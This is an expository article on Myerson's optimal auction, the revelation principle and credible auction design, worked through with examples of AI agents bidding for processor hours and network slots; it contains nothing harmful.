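# Myerson's optimal auction and the revelation principle for AI agents that bid for compute and data-transfer capacity

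## What the auction allocates and what the agents report

An optimal auction is a selling rule that earns the seller as much as possible, on average, when only the buyers know what the item is worth to them. Roger Myerson derived the form of such a rule in 1981. His derivation uses the revelation principle, a theorem that lets the designer consider only rules that ask each bidder for its private information and make it best for the bidder to answer honestly. Both results belong to mechanism design, the branch of economics that starts with a desired outcome and looks for rules under which self-interested parties will bring it about. The theory was developed for people and firms, but in principle it applies just as well to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on someone's behalf and need processor time and network capacity to do it.

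Suppose a pool of processors has one free hour at nine in the morning, and three agents want it. One answers customers of an online shop, who leave if replies are slow. Another is finishing a sales forecast for a noon meeting. The third is sorting a photo archive that nobody will open this week. The pool's owner can't see these differences in the requests, so it asks each agent how much a delay would cost. If the highest answer wins the hour and nobody has to pay, every agent will say its job is urgent, and the owner will learn nothing. The same happens when several agents want one ten-minute window on a congested network link. An auction ties payment to the answers, and its designer has to find prices at which each agent does best by answering truthfully and, if the owner wants income, choose the ones among them that raise the most.

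### Who bids, and for whom

The platform, here the owner of the pool, is the party that owns or allocates the capacity and runs the auction. The operator, here the shop, is the person or firm whose work is being run, and it bears the gains and losses. The agent is the AI system that submits the bid. Textbook auction theory doesn't need to separate the operator from the agent, because its bidder spends its own money on what it wants. With AI agents, the operator pays but the agent chooses the bid, and the agent may have acquired its own aims in training.

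These agents are learned bidders, so their bids come from training or experience rather than a fixed instruction such as "bid $5". Some are language models. *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute* (Salmon, 2025) describes compute markets in which an agent turns a goal in plain English into a detailed, structured bid. Others are bidding algorithms that adjust to past rounds. *Inference Auctions* (Harris, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) presents one for users who compete for faster answers from a language model. The operator supplies a value *v* for each request and a total budget. The algorithm bids *αv*, where *α* = 1/(1 + *μ*), and *μ* starts at zero, so it begins by bidding the full value. If a round costs more than the budget's per-round share, the algorithm raises *μ* and bids a smaller fraction of *v*. If a round costs less, it lowers *μ* and bids a larger fraction. Over *T* rounds in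 a stable environment, its expected shortfall against the best bids in hindsight grows no faster than the square root of *T*, so the shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. The algorithm learns only how much to scale its bids and relies on the operator for the value of each request.

### Selling capacity and buying it

When a platform sells capacity, each agent reports its delay cost, which is the amount its operator loses if the platform refuses it the slot. This delay cost is the slot's value to the operator. If a shop would lose $9 of business without a one-hour slot, the slot is worth $9 to the shop, and the shop should pay no more than that.

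Harris and colleagues use a graded version of this report. Each user says how much it would be worth to move a request from the back of the queue to the front, and a request that lands ahead of half the others gets half that value. They chose this linear relationship to keep the report to one number, but it cannot represent a deadline. A forecast due at noon keeps almost all its value until noon, then loses it all.

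When the platform buys, the agents are suppliers, and each reports its cost of providing the work or capacity, including electricity, hardware and other jobs turned away. Fluence (2026) launched a marketplace of this kind in August, in which AI teams solicit competing bids from providers for reserved clusters of GPUs, the processors that do most AI computation. The mathematics is the same as when the platform sells, with the signs reversed. Suppliers are tempted to overstate their costs, just as buyers are tempted to understate what a purchase is worth to them.

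### What counts as an honest auction

A bidder's private information is its type. Here that is usually one number, a value *v* when the platform sells or a cost *c* when it buys. The platform does not know the number but has a prior, a probability distribution from which it believes each type is drawn; it might think every delay cost between $0 and $10 equally likely. A direct mechanism is a rule that takes one reported type from each bidder and returns an allocation and payments. Write *x* for the bidder's chance of winning (or its share of the capacity) and *p* for the money that changes hands. The standard assumption is quasi-linear utility, under which money counts one for one:

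- when the platform sells, the bidder's payoff is *vx* − *p*;
- when the platform buys, it is *p* − *cx*.

A mechanism is incentive compatible if honest reporting maximizes this payoff. In the stronger form, dominant-strategy incentive compatibility, honesty is optimal whatever the other bidders report. In the weaker form, Bayesian incentive compatibility, honesty is optimal only on average, when the others are honest and their types follow the prior. The difference matters for learned bidders. An agent needs no beliefs about its rivals under the dominant-strategy form, but under the Bayesian form, an agent with wrong beliefs about them, perhaps because it trained against unusual rivals, can conclude that lying would increase its payoff, and that conclusion may be correct.

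The platform also needs bidders to participate. A mechanism is individually rational if an honest bidder expects to do at least as well by taking part as by staying out, which normally means an expected payoff of zero or more.

The simplest auction with all these properties is the second-price auction, which William Vickrey analysed in 1961. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Say the hour is worth $9 to the shop, $6 to the forecaster and $1 to the photo sorter, and all three report honestly. The shop wins, pays $6 and gains $3.

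If the shop lies and reports $7 or $50, nothing changes, because the price is still the forecaster's $6. If it reports $5, it loses the hour and its $3 gain. The forecaster gets nothing whether it reports its true $6 or any other number below $9. To win, it must report more than $9, and then it pays $9 for something worth $6. The photo sorter would also have to report more than $9 to win, and would lose $8.

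Reporting its true value is a bidder's best strategy whatever its rivals bid. Let *m* be the highest rival bid. The bidder's report decides whether it wins, but if it wins, it pays *m* regardless of what it reported. It profits from winning only when its value is above *m*, and a truthful report makes it win when its value is above *m* and lose when its value is below, even though it doesn't know *m*. Economists call *m* the threshold payment, the report below which the winner would have lost. In the buying version, the lowest offer wins and the platform pays the second-lowest. With costs of $4, $6 and $9, the $4 supplier gets the job and receives $6.

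The platform gives up revenue to get honest reports. It sold the shop an hour of processor time for $6, though the shop valued it at $9. The $3 difference is an information rent, profit that a bidder keeps because only it knows its type. A reserve price, the lowest price at which the platform will sell, can recover some of that rent. A reserve of $8 would have brought in $8, but a reserve of $10 would have left the processors idle. Myerson's formula calculates a good reserve from a prior over bidders' types.

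Even in this small case, the argument for honesty assumes that the agent knows the $9 and cares about the operator's $3. It also assumes that spending a dollar this round doesn't limit what the agent can spend later, which is false if the agent has a budget. The bidding algorithm of Harris and colleagues therefore scales its bids down, even though each separate auction rewards truthful bids. The ranking of requests would stay the same if all users scaled by the same factor, but they use different factors. In simulations over 60 rounds, the total value that users got from their places in the queue was about 10 percent lower on average than in a single honest auction.

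### How platforms share compute today

Most sellers of AI computing post a short menu of prices and let customers choose, rather than asking them to report a delay cost. Anthropic's *Service tiers* lists a priority tier for organizations that have already committed to buying capacity, a standard tier with best-effort availability, and a batch tier for work that can wait, though the company now labels the scheme "legacy". OpenAI's *Fast mode*, called priority processing until July 30, 2026, offers speeds up to 2.5 times the standard. OpenAI also sells "flex" processing at its batch rates to customers who accept slower answers and an occasional refusal.

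A customer's choice from such a menu is a coarse report of how much they would lose to a delay. The shop would buy speed and the photo sorter would not, but a customer who would lose 50 cents to a delay and one who would lose $500 may both pick the fast tier. The platform cannot tell from their choices whom to serve first when that tier fills up. This is Harris and colleagues' main complaint about current pricing, which typically offers two or three tiers.

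Rate limits cap how much each customer can use. Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes a token bucket, in which each customer has an allowance that shrinks with use and refills continuously up to a maximum. Customers are not guaranteed any minimum amount. One stated purpose of the limits is to distribute resources fairly among users, but they don't take urgency into account, so an agent that has used up its allowance must wait even if its request is urgent. When the machines are busy, requests within the limits go into a queue, which the server processes in order of arrival or in whatever order is most efficient for it.

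Clients negotiate large purchases by telling a vendor what they need and getting a quote. Salmon calls this system clunky for buyers, who cannot easily shop around, and pleasant for vendors, who gain pricing power from it.

### The first moves towards auctions

In July 2025 Auctionomics and OneChronos announced a partnership to build a financial market for GPU capacity. Auctionomics is the market-design firm co-founded by Paul Milgrom, who shared the 2020 Nobel prize for auction theory, and OneChronos runs an electronic venue for trading shares. Their plan combines forwards, which are contracts that fix a price today for capacity delivered later, with combinatorial auctions, in which participants bid on bundles. A bidder could say that it wants newer chips but would take more hours on older ones at a discount, or that it needs an unbroken stretch of time. Such a bid contains much more information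 than a single delay cost, so Myerson's theory, in which each bidder reports one number, does not directly cover it.

The item for sale was hard to define because buyers think in tokens, the units of text that models process, while sellers think in clusters of GPUs over periods of time, according to Upstarts Media's *The Startup And Nobel Prize Winner Building The First GPU Auction Market*. Milgrom would not explain how the partners had reconciled these units. The OneChronos founder Kelly Littlepage told Upstarts Media that the goal was "the bazaar for the AI agents of the future". In September 2025, Salmon reported hints that the market would open soon, but it does not appear to have opened by December 2026.

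Meta's plans are vaguer still, with no date or auction rules. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), on July 29, Mark Zuckerberg said he expected more of the company's AI agents for businesses to work like its advertising, where customers pay only for results. He said that "over time" this would let Meta "run an efficient auction over our compute". This suggests a different report from the one in the nine o'clock example, because a business that pays per result would presumably bid what a sale is worth to it, and Meta would have to work out what that implies about the value of an hour of processing.

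In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) make the broadest case for letting agents bid. They imagine giving every user the same amount of a virtual currency, which the users' agents spend on shared resources such as computing power and high-priority execution slots. Ideally, the size of a bid would reflect how much the user wants the resource. They judge the result by the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's envy test, under which no user should prefer another's bundle and leftover currency to their own. The auction is designed for fairness rather than for a platform's revenue. A bid of half an agent's allowance on one slot shows how much its user wants that slot relative to other resources, but not how many dollars the user would pay for it. Tomašev and colleagues concede that equal allowances may not produce equal outcomes, because a more capable agent may bid more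 cleverly or get more out of the same resources. They also say that agents would need a deep understanding of their users and precise instructions to bid sensibly, with extra approval for high bids.

Harris and colleagues built an auction that orders waiting requests by bid but runs requests that begin with the same text together, so that the server can reuse work it has already done. It therefore ranks whole groups by their average bid. It charges Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) prices, under which each user pays for the loss its bids cause the others. With a single slot for sale, this is the second-price auction, and the shop pays the $6 that the forecaster loses. On a real server with one GPU, the auction raised the total value to users by 12 to 18.6 percent over a schedule that grouped requests the same way but ignored bids, when the values of different requests were independent. Response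 times were virtually unchanged. Ranking purely by bid produced nominally more value but made average waits as much as 12 times longer. The tests used synthetic values and truthful bids, so the gains are what a platform could expect from honest bidders, and the tests don't show whether real agents would bid honestly.

A start-up has offered actual hardware by auction, under a rule that does not reward honest bids. Computable's *Buy GPU hours for the exact weeks you need* (2026) invited sealed bids until July 31 for GPU nodes by the week, from August to the following January. Each bid named a number of nodes, the weeks and a price, and winners pay what they bid. An agent that values a node at $9 and bids $9 gains nothing by winning. It does better to guess the highest rival bid and go slightly over it, so its bid reflects its forecast of other bids as well as its own needs.

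## Why a designer can ask for costs directly

An agent that bids in Computable's pay-as-bid auction has to work out how far below its value to bid. The platform could instead ask the agent for its value, calculate what a bidder with that value ought to bid, and enter that bid in the same auction. An agent that understood the arrangement would report its true value, because any other number would make the platform enter the wrong bid.

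The revelation principle generalizes this idea. A direct mechanism with honest reports can achieve whatever an auction achieves when every bidder plays its best strategy. A seller can invent an unlimited number of auctions, with any number of rounds, fees and kinds of bid, so nobody can compare them all one by one. The principle allowed Myerson (1981), in *Optimal Auction Design*, to search only the incentive-compatible direct mechanisms.

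### A first-price auction that halves the bids

Suppose two agents want the same hour of processor time. Each values it at between 0 and 1, and each thinks the other's value is equally likely to be anywhere in that range. The higher bidder wins and pays its bid.

If the rival bids half its value, its bid is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and ½, so a bid of *b* in that range wins with probability 2*b*. A bidder with value *v* then expects to earn (*v* − *b*) × 2*b*, which is largest at *b* = *v*/2. The best response to a rival that bids half its value is therefore to do the same. When both agents bid this way, the auction is in equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing only its own bid.

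In the direct version, the platform asks for values, halves each report and runs the same auction. A bidder who reports *r* beats an honest rival with probability *r* and pays *r*/2 if it wins, so it expects

(*v* − *r*/2) × *r*.

The slope of this expression is *v* − *r*, so the bidder earns the most at *r* = *v*. An agent with a value of 0.8 expects to earn 0.32 if it reports truthfully. If it reports 0.6, it pays less but wins less often, and expects to earn 0.30. If it reports 1, it always wins but pays too much, and again expects to earn 0.30.

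The same method works when the platform buys. Suppose two suppliers have costs between 0 and 1, and each is paid its own offer. In equilibrium, a supplier with cost *c* pads its offer to (1 + *c*)/2. If the platform instead asks for costs and adds this padding itself, each supplier has a reason to report *c*.

### The general argument

For any auction, let *s*(*v*) be the bid that a bidder of type *v* makes in equilibrium. This bid can be a number or a complete plan for a hundred rounds. The platform can instead ask bidders to report their types, compute each bidder's equilibrium bid from its report, and apply the original auction's rules to those bids. If everyone reports honestly, the bids, allocation and payments are the same as in the original auction, so the platform and the bidders have the same expected payoffs.

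If a bidder of type *v* reports *r*, the platform bids *s*(*r*) for it instead of *s*(*v*). The bidder could have bid *s*(*r*) in the original auction, but *s*(*v*) was its best bid, so it gains nothing by misreporting. In Myerson's phrase, a bidder who gains by lying to the seller could already have gained in the original auction by "lying to himself".

Conitzer (2006) proves the principle in two forms in *Computational Aspects of Preference Aggregation*. The forms differ only in what "best bid" means. Here *u*(*a*, *b*) is the payoff of a bidder of type *v* who bids *a* while its rivals bid *b*.

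- In the dominant-strategy form, *u*(*s*(*v*), *b*) ≥ *u*(*s*(*r*), *b*) for every possible *b*. The direct version is then dominant-strategy incentive compatible.
- In the Bayesian form, the same inequality holds only on average, when the rivals' types follow the prior and they play their equilibrium bids. The direct version is then Bayesian incentive compatible.

The halved first-price auction is an example of the Bayesian form. Brown University's *Mechanism Design and the Revelation Principle* (2025) illustrates the dominant-strategy form with an auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays twice the second-highest bid. If the highest rival bid is *m*, a bidder wants to win only when its value is above 2*m*, and bidding half its value ensures this whatever the others do. The direct version halves every report and charges the winner twice the second-highest halved report. The halving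 and doubling cancel, which leaves the ordinary second-price auction.

Allan Gibbard formulated the first version of the revelation principle in 1973, according to *Popular information* (2007), a summary of that year's Nobel prize in economics, which Myerson shared. In 1979, Partha Dasgupta, Peter Hammond and Eric Maskin extended it to the Bayesian case, and Myerson did so independently. Myerson later gave the most general statement. *A Revelation Principle* (1993), by one of the principle's discoverers, says that several economists found it "more or less independently during the 1970s".

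### What the principle rules out

The revelation principle lets a designer rule out outcomes. If no direct mechanism that gives agents reason to report honestly can produce an outcome, then no auction, negotiation or price list can produce it in equilibrium either. But the principle does not make agents bid honestly in any particular auction. If a platform runs a first-price auction and labels the bid box "your true value", agents will still bid less than that.

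Suppose one agent could sell an hour of compute to another, and each knows only its own value for the hour. Ideally, they would trade whenever the buyer values it more. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Maskin in 1979, and Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite in 1983, showed that no honest direct mechanism can guarantee this if both agents can refuse to trade and nobody subsidizes them. The revelation principle extends the result to every other trading mechanism. When each value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, even the best mechanism misses the trades in which the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by less than ¼.

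*A Revelation Principle* notes that readers often mistake this necessary condition for a sufficient one. An outcome can meet the condition and still fail to occur, because honesty may be only one of several equilibria. Even the second-price auction has bad equilibria. Suppose the photo sorter from the nine o'clock example, whose job is worth $1, always bids $50, and the shop and the forecaster always bid nothing. The photo sorter gets the hour for free. To win the hour, the shop would have to bid more than $50 and then pay $50 for something worth $9, so no agent gains by changing its bid alone. The shop has no reason to start bidding nothing, since an honest bid is never worse for it, but a learning agent that has always lost might well do so.

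Whitmeyer (2026), in *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle*, proves that the revelation principle holds in every environment only if the designer assumes that bidders will play the designer's favourite equilibrium. In the simplest example, each of two agents holds one private bit, and both lose if one reports truthfully while the other lies. Both telling the truth and both lying are equilibria, and the designer prefers the truth. An extra message solves the problem if it leaves an agent better off than any lie, but worse off than the truth once nobody lies. Rational agents then discard the lies, then the extra message, which leaves only the truth. A direct mechanism has exactly as many reports as types, so it cannot include the extra message, and Whitmeyer shows that no direct mechanism can do as well.

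Money changes the answer. If payments can be of any size and the agents' types are independent, Whitmeyer shows, a direct mechanism can get as close as the designer likes to the original payoff and have honesty as its *only* equilibrium. The method adds side bets between agents. Suppose an honest first agent would report *A* with probability *p*, and an honest second agent would report *B* with probability *q*. The platform computes

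(1 if the first reports *A*, otherwise 0, minus *p*) × (1 if the second reports *B*, otherwise 0, minus *q*),

pays this amount to one agent and charges it to the other. Against an honest opponent the bet is worth zero on average, whatever the agent reports, so it doesn't disturb the incentive to be honest. If the opponent's reports depart from their honest frequencies, the bet becomes worth exploiting, and with large enough bets no dishonest equilibrium survives. A platform would have to know the prior to set *p* and *q*, and agents with fixed budgets might not be able to cover the bets.

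### What the platform and the agents must be able to do

The halving rule is right only for the prior in the example. Suppose the platform still uses it when the rival's value never exceeds 0.5. An agent with a value of 0.8 always wins and pays 0.40 if it reports honestly, but it could report just over 0.5, still always win, and pay about 0.25. In an ordinary first-price auction, the agent would make this adjustment itself, and the platform would not need to know anything about the distribution. In the direct version, the platform makes the adjustment, so a platform with the wrong prior gives agents a reason to lie. Dominant-strategy mechanisms don't have this weakness, which is a good reason to prefer them when the bidders are new and the platform has little data.

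In principle, the platform also needs to know the equilibrium, which can be very hard to compute. In *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, Dube (2026) lists four things that the construction uses and designers rarely have: the equilibrium, the prior, a trusted party to run the mechanism, and a channel that can carry a bidder's full type. Dube argues that AI agents now help to supply them, since a trained bidding agent may have learned both a good strategy and a rough prior from data. The operator then reports to its own agent, and reporting honestly is optimal only if the agent serves the operator well.

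Reporting a type is easy when it is a single delay cost, but harder when agents want combinations. An agent that might use any selection of 20 one-hour slots has 1,048,575 possible bundles and must report a value for each one in a direct mechanism. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) makes this point about shopping agents, for which ranking hundreds of products takes a lot of effort but giving a few weights, such as how much price and battery life matter, takes little. If thinking and communicating reduce an agent's payoff enough, honest reporting stops being an equilibrium. *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014) gives a deliberately extreme example in which a player earns 1 for doing nothing and 0 for any computation, so it never reports its type. The proof of the revelation principle also assumes that every type can send every report, though *Dynamic Mechanism and Information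 Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) has a version for agents that can hide a capability but not fake one.

Conitzer and Sandholm (2004), in *Computational criticisms of the revelation principle*, went further and found a setting in which a dishonest mechanism beats the best honest one. Conitzer's thesis gives the proof, which a scheduling story can illustrate. A platform must choose *k* jobs to run together, and some pairs of jobs conflict. Finding *k* jobs without any conflict is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. There are two agents:

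- The first may have a favourite set of jobs, worth 4 to it if the set is conflict-free and 3 if not. If it has no favourite, any conflict-free set is worth 1 to it and any other set is worth nothing.
- The second reports nothing. It gets 2 from any set with a conflict and 0 from any set without one.

The best honest mechanism runs the first agent's favourite set if the agent names one. If the agent says it has no favourite, the platform must find a conflict-free set for it, because otherwise the agent could get such a set by naming it as its favourite. So the platform has to solve the hard problem, and the two agents get a total of 1.

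The mechanism can instead run any set *with* a conflict when the first agent reports no favourite. Such a set is easy to find and gives a total of 2. This gives the first agent a reason to lie, but it gains from lying only if it finds a conflict-free set itself. The outcome is as good as under the honest mechanism if the agent finds one, and better if it doesn't.

This result should not worry most auction designers. Conitzer and Sandholm proved it only for mechanisms without payments or randomization and left the other cases open. The proof also relies on a problem that is hard in the worst case, and a capable agent may solve most of the instances it meets. With one number per bidder and one slot for sale, the calculations are trivial for everyone.

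### The platform has to keep to its rule

An honest report gives the platform information that it could use against the bidder. Suppose one agent reports 0.80 in a second-price auction and its highest rival reports 0.60. The agent should pay 0.60. If only the platform sees the bids, it can claim that the second bid was 0.79 and collect 0.79. The winner still gains 0.01 and cannot detect the lie, because a rival could have bid 0.79.

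In *Credible Auctions*, Akbarpour and Li (2020) call an auction credible if the auctioneer cannot gain from any deviation that has an "innocent explanation" for each bidder. A deviation has one if the bidder's own messages and result are consistent with the auctioneer having followed the rules. As evidence that auctioneers are tempted to deviate, they quote a 2017 report that some online advertising exchanges raised their price floors after the bids came in, and a Connecticut auctioneer who admitted charging a trusting elderly customer his full mail bid on every lot.

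Agents that expect this treatment will stop reporting honestly. If the platform always charges the winner just under its bid, the second-price auction is effectively a first-price auction, and the agents in the two-bidder example should bid half their values. The platform's average revenue is then ⅓, the same as from an honestly run second-price auction, so it gains from cheating only until the agents adjust their bids.

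Akbarpour and Li prove that no revenue-maximizing auction has all three properties in the table. They assume that values are drawn independently from the same well-behaved distribution, and that only the winner pays. Each auction uses the best reserve price.

| Auction | One sealed bid each | Honesty is a dominant strategy | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | Yes | No | Yes |
| Second-price | Yes | Yes | No |
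| Ascending | No | Yes | Yes |

The conflict arises because honesty is a dominant strategy only if the winner's price depends on the other bids. In a sealed auction, the platform sees all the bids before it announces that price, and the winner cannot check them. The same problem affects the VCG prices that Harris and colleagues charge for places in a queue. Pay-as-bid rules like Computable's don't reward honest bids, but the winner knows that it paid the right amount. The halved first-price auction gets honest reports and still lets the winner check the price, which is half of its own report. It doesn't contradict the trilemma, because its honesty is only Bayesian and depends on the prior being right.

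An ascending auction protects bidders because the price stops rising once only one bidder remains, so the platform never learns how much more the winner would have paid. Suppose the rival drops out at 0.60. The platform can sell at 0.60, or it can pretend that the rival is still bidding and let the price climb to 0.79. As far as the platform knows, the remaining agent's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.60 and 1, so the agent stays in until 0.79 with probability 0.525. Bluffing therefore earns 0.41 on average, well below the 0.60 the platform could have had. The drawback of an ascending auction is that its rounds take time. Akbarpour and Li note that some advertising auctions have to finish in milliseconds, which is too short for several rounds, and an auction for places in a server's queue has the same problem. A sale of next month's GPU clusters could easily take an afternoon,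 which leaves enough time for an ascending auction.

If speed matters, the platform has other ways to commit to the rules. Akbarpour and Li point out that the problem disappears if all bidders announce their bids publicly and simultaneously, though each operator then shows its competitors what a delay would cost it. Cryptography can give the same protection while revealing less. In the deferred revelation auction of Matheus Ferreira and Matthew Weinberg, each bidder first sends a commitment, which hides the bid but prevents the bidder from changing it. The bidders reveal their bids only after everyone has seen all the commitments. To use a fake bid of 0.79, the platform would have to commit to it before it knew about the 0.80. Bidders also leave a deposit, which they lose if they refuse to reveal their bid. Without the deposit, the platform could commit to dozens of fake bids and reveal only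 the most profitable one. The auction takes two rounds, and *Credible, Strategyproof, Optimal, and Bounded Expected-Round Single-Item Auctions for all Distributions* (2022) extends the approach to a much wider range of value distributions.

A platform that could use the processors itself raises a further difficulty, because only the platform knows what the hour is worth to it. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) shows that when the seller's own cost is private, even the optimal first-price auction is no longer credible, though the ascending auction still is.

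*Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (Lovén, Gujar and colleagues, 2026) extends the trilemma from a single item to compute and network capacity that many agents share through common bottlenecks. In its computed examples, a platform that invented bids gained 0.9 to 2.2 percent of the total value the market created. The cheating moved money from the operators to the platform without reducing that total. The gain per auction is modest, but the calculation assumes that agents keep bidding honestly. Besides public bids and cryptographic commitments, Lovén and colleagues propose that the party running the auction should neither receive the payments nor own any part of a business that does, because even a small stake restores the incentive to cheat. Under this remedy, a firm that bundles capacity from several providers and earns a share of the payments can still profit by understating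 its capacity.

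## Computing who wins and what they pay

The revelation principle lets the platform consider only direct mechanisms in which agents report honestly, but there are still infinitely many of these, each combining a rule for choosing the winner with a rule for setting payments. Myerson showed that once the platform has decided who wins for every possible set of reports, the need to make honest reporting worthwhile fixes the payments, apart from a flat fee or subsidy. The platform then only has to find the most profitable rule for choosing the winner.

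The derivation assumes that each agent's type is a single number, independent of the other agents' types, and that the platform knows the prior. *F*(*v*) is the probability that an agent's value is *v* or less, and *f*(*v*) is the density, which measures how common values close to *v* are. If every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, *F*(*v*) = *v* and *f*(*v*) = 1.

### How honesty fixes the payments

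Take one agent and suppose that the others report honestly. Let *x*(*r*) be its chance of winning if it reports *r*, and *p*(*r*) the amount it then expects to pay. An honest agent with value *v* expects a profit of

*U*(*v*) = *v* *x*(*v*) − *p*(*v*).

If it reports *r* instead, it wins as often and pays as much as an honest agent whose value really is *r*, but each win is worth *v* − *r* more to it. It therefore expects *U*(*r*) + (*v* − *r*) *x*(*r*), and honesty is optimal only if *U*(*v*) is at least this large. An agent with value *r* must likewise have no reason to report *v*. When *v* is larger than *r*, the two conditions together give

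(*v* − *r*) *x*(*r*) ≤ *U*(*v*) − *U*(*r*) ≤ (*v* − *r*) *x*(*v*).

So *x*(*v*) cannot be smaller than *x*(*r*), which means that an agent's chance of winning must never fall as its report rises. The inequalities also show how fast profit grows. When *r* is very close to *v*, each extra unit of value adds about *x*(*v*) to the agent's profit. An agent that wins 60 percent of the time gains 60 cents if its value rises by a dollar. Adding up these gains from zero gives

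*U*(*v*) = *U*(0) + ∫₀ᵛ *x*(*t*) d*t*.

A platform that wants revenue leaves no profit to an agent whose job is worth nothing, so it sets *U*(0) = 0. The payment is then

*p*(*v*) = *v* *x*(*v*) − ∫₀ᵛ *x*(*t*) d*t*.

The integral is the information rent. These conditions are sufficient as well as necessary for truthful reporting. If an agent with value *v* reports a lower number *r*, it loses the integral of *x*(*t*) − *x*(*r*) over types *t* from *r* to *v*. This loss is never negative if *x* never falls, so the agent can't gain by underreporting. The same argument works for reports that are too high.

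In the first-price auction that halves the reports, an agent with value *v* wins with probability *v*. Its rent (expected profit) is *v*²/2, or 0.32 for a value of 0.8, as before. In a second-price auction between the same two agents, an agent with a value of 0.8 also wins 80 percent of the time and pays 0.4 on average when it wins, so its expected profit is again 0.32. Myerson's revenue equivalence theorem shows more generally that any two auctions earn the same average revenue if they always choose the same winner and leave the same profit to the lowest type. A platform can't raise its average revenue by switching from first-price to second-price payments unless the switch changes who wins.

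In most auctions the reports determine the winner, so if rivals' reports are held fixed, an agent's chance of winning jumps from 0 to 1 when its own report passes some threshold *m*. For a winner, the integral is then *v* − *m*, and the formula gives a payment of *m*. This payment makes honesty a dominant strategy, because the argument holds for each set of rival reports separately.

### Expected revenue as virtual value

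To find an agent's average payment, the platform averages *p*(*v*) over all the values the agent might have. The difficult part is the average rent, which is an integral inside an integral. The University of Edinburgh's *Optimal Auctions* (2026), a set of lecture slides, solves it by changing the order of integration. The chance of winning at type *t* adds to the rent of every type above *t*, and those types have a total probability of 1 − *F*(*t*). The average rent is therefore the integral of *x*(*t*)(1 − *F*(*t*)), and the average payment is

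∫ *x*(*v*) [*v* − (1 − *F*(*v*))/*f*(*v*)] *f*(*v*) d*v*.

The expression in square brackets is the virtual value. Summing the formula over the agents shows that the expected revenue of any honest auction equals the expected virtual value of the winner, counted as zero when nobody wins.

Bulow and Roberts (1989), in *The Simple Economics of Optimal Auctions*, explain the virtual value as marginal revenue, the extra income a monopolist gets from selling slightly more. If one agent's value is uniform on [0,1] and the platform posts a price of 0.80, the platform sells with probability 0.20 and earns 0.1600 on average. At a price of 0.79, it sells with probability 0.21 and earns 0.1659. The extra 0.01 of probability adds 0.0059 of revenue, a rate of 0.59, which is close to the virtual value of 0.6 at 0.80. The rate is lower than the price because the platform also gives a discount of 0.01 to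 every type that would have paid 0.80. At a price of 0.30, where the virtual value is −0.4, most types would already pay, and a cut to 0.29 reduces revenue from 0.2100 to 0.2059.

Under the best rule, the platform calculates each agent's virtual value from its report and gives the slot to the agent with the highest one, if it is positive. The winner pays the lowest amount it could have reported and still won. If no virtual value is positive, the slot stays idle. A platform that would gain *v*₀ by using the slot itself sells only when the highest virtual value is above *v*₀.

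This works without modification if the prior is regular, meaning that the virtual value rises with the value, because a higher report then never lowers an agent's chance of winning.

### Two agents with the same prior

Suppose two agents want a slot and each has a delay cost *v* drawn uniformly from [0,1]. The virtual value is *v* − (1 − *v*)/1 = 2*v* − 1, which is positive when *v* is above 0.5. The formula is the same for both agents, so the agent with the higher report also has the higher virtual value, and the optimal auction is a second-price auction with a reserve of 0.5.

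| Reports | Virtual values | Outcome | Price with no reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.3 | 0.6 and −0.4 | Higher bidder pays 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 0.8 and 0.7 | 0.6 and 0.4 | Higher bidder pays 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 0.4 and 0.3 | −0.2 and −0.4 | Slot stays idle | 0.3 |

With reports of 0.8 and 0.3, the reserve of 0.5 gains the platform 0.2. With reports of 0.4 and 0.3, it costs the platform 0.3. On average, the gains exceed the losses. Half the time, exactly one value is above 0.5, and the price is 0.5. A quarter of the time, both values are above 0.5, and the lower one, which sets the price, averages ⅔. The platform earns nothing in the remaining quarter, so its expected revenue is ½ × ½ + ¼ × ⅔ = 5/12. Without a reserve, it would be ⅓, the average of the lower value.

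Hu, Han and colleagues note in *Applying Opponent Modeling for Automatic Bidding in Online Repeated Auctions* (2024) that each agent's expected profit is 1/12 under the optimal auction. Without the reserve, it would be 1/6. The reserve reduces the agents' combined profit by 1/6, but the platform gains 1/12. The other 1/12 is the value of the jobs that nobody runs because both reports are below 0.5.

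The best reserve does not depend on how many agents take part. If every delay cost between $0 and $10 is equally likely, the reserve for the nine o'clock processor hour is $5, whether one agent wants it or fifty. When the shop, the forecaster and the photo sorter all bid honestly, the price is still the forecaster's $6. The reserve matters less as more agents bid, because at least two bids will usually exceed it. The slot sits idle a quarter of the time with two agents and one time in 1,024 with ten.

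Jeremy Bulow and Paul Klemperer generalized this comparison. They proved that if all bidders have the same regular prior, a second-price auction with no reserve and one extra bidder earns at least as much as the optimal auction without that bidder. For example, three agents with uniform delay costs bring in ½ with no reserve, which is more than the 5/12 from two agents with the optimal reserve. Roughgarden (2016), in *Revenue-Maximizing Auctions*, draws the usual lesson that a seller should work on attracting serious bidders before learning more about their preferences.

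Reserves still matter when bidders are few. Roughgarden describes a 2008 experiment at Yahoo, which had charged a minimum of 10 cents per click for every search ad. Michael Ostrovsky and Michael Schwarz calculated optimal reserves for about half a million search terms and found that many should have been 30 or 40 cents. Yahoo moved its reserves only halfway to the new figures, and its auction revenue rose by several percent. The change worked especially well for valuable search terms with fewer than six bidders. Moving only halfway probably sacrificed little revenue, because revenue changes little near the best reserve. In the two-agent example, a reserve of 0.4 earns 0.408 and a reserve of 0.6 earns 0.405, compared with 0.417 at the best reserve.

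### When one agent usually needs the slot more

Suppose agent A's delay cost is uniform on [0,1], and agent B, which runs bigger jobs, has a delay cost uniform on [0,2]. For B, *F*(*v*) = *v*/2 and *f*(*v*) = ½, so its virtual value is 2*v* − 2 and its reserve is 1. A's virtual value is still 2*v* − 1 and its reserve is 0.5.

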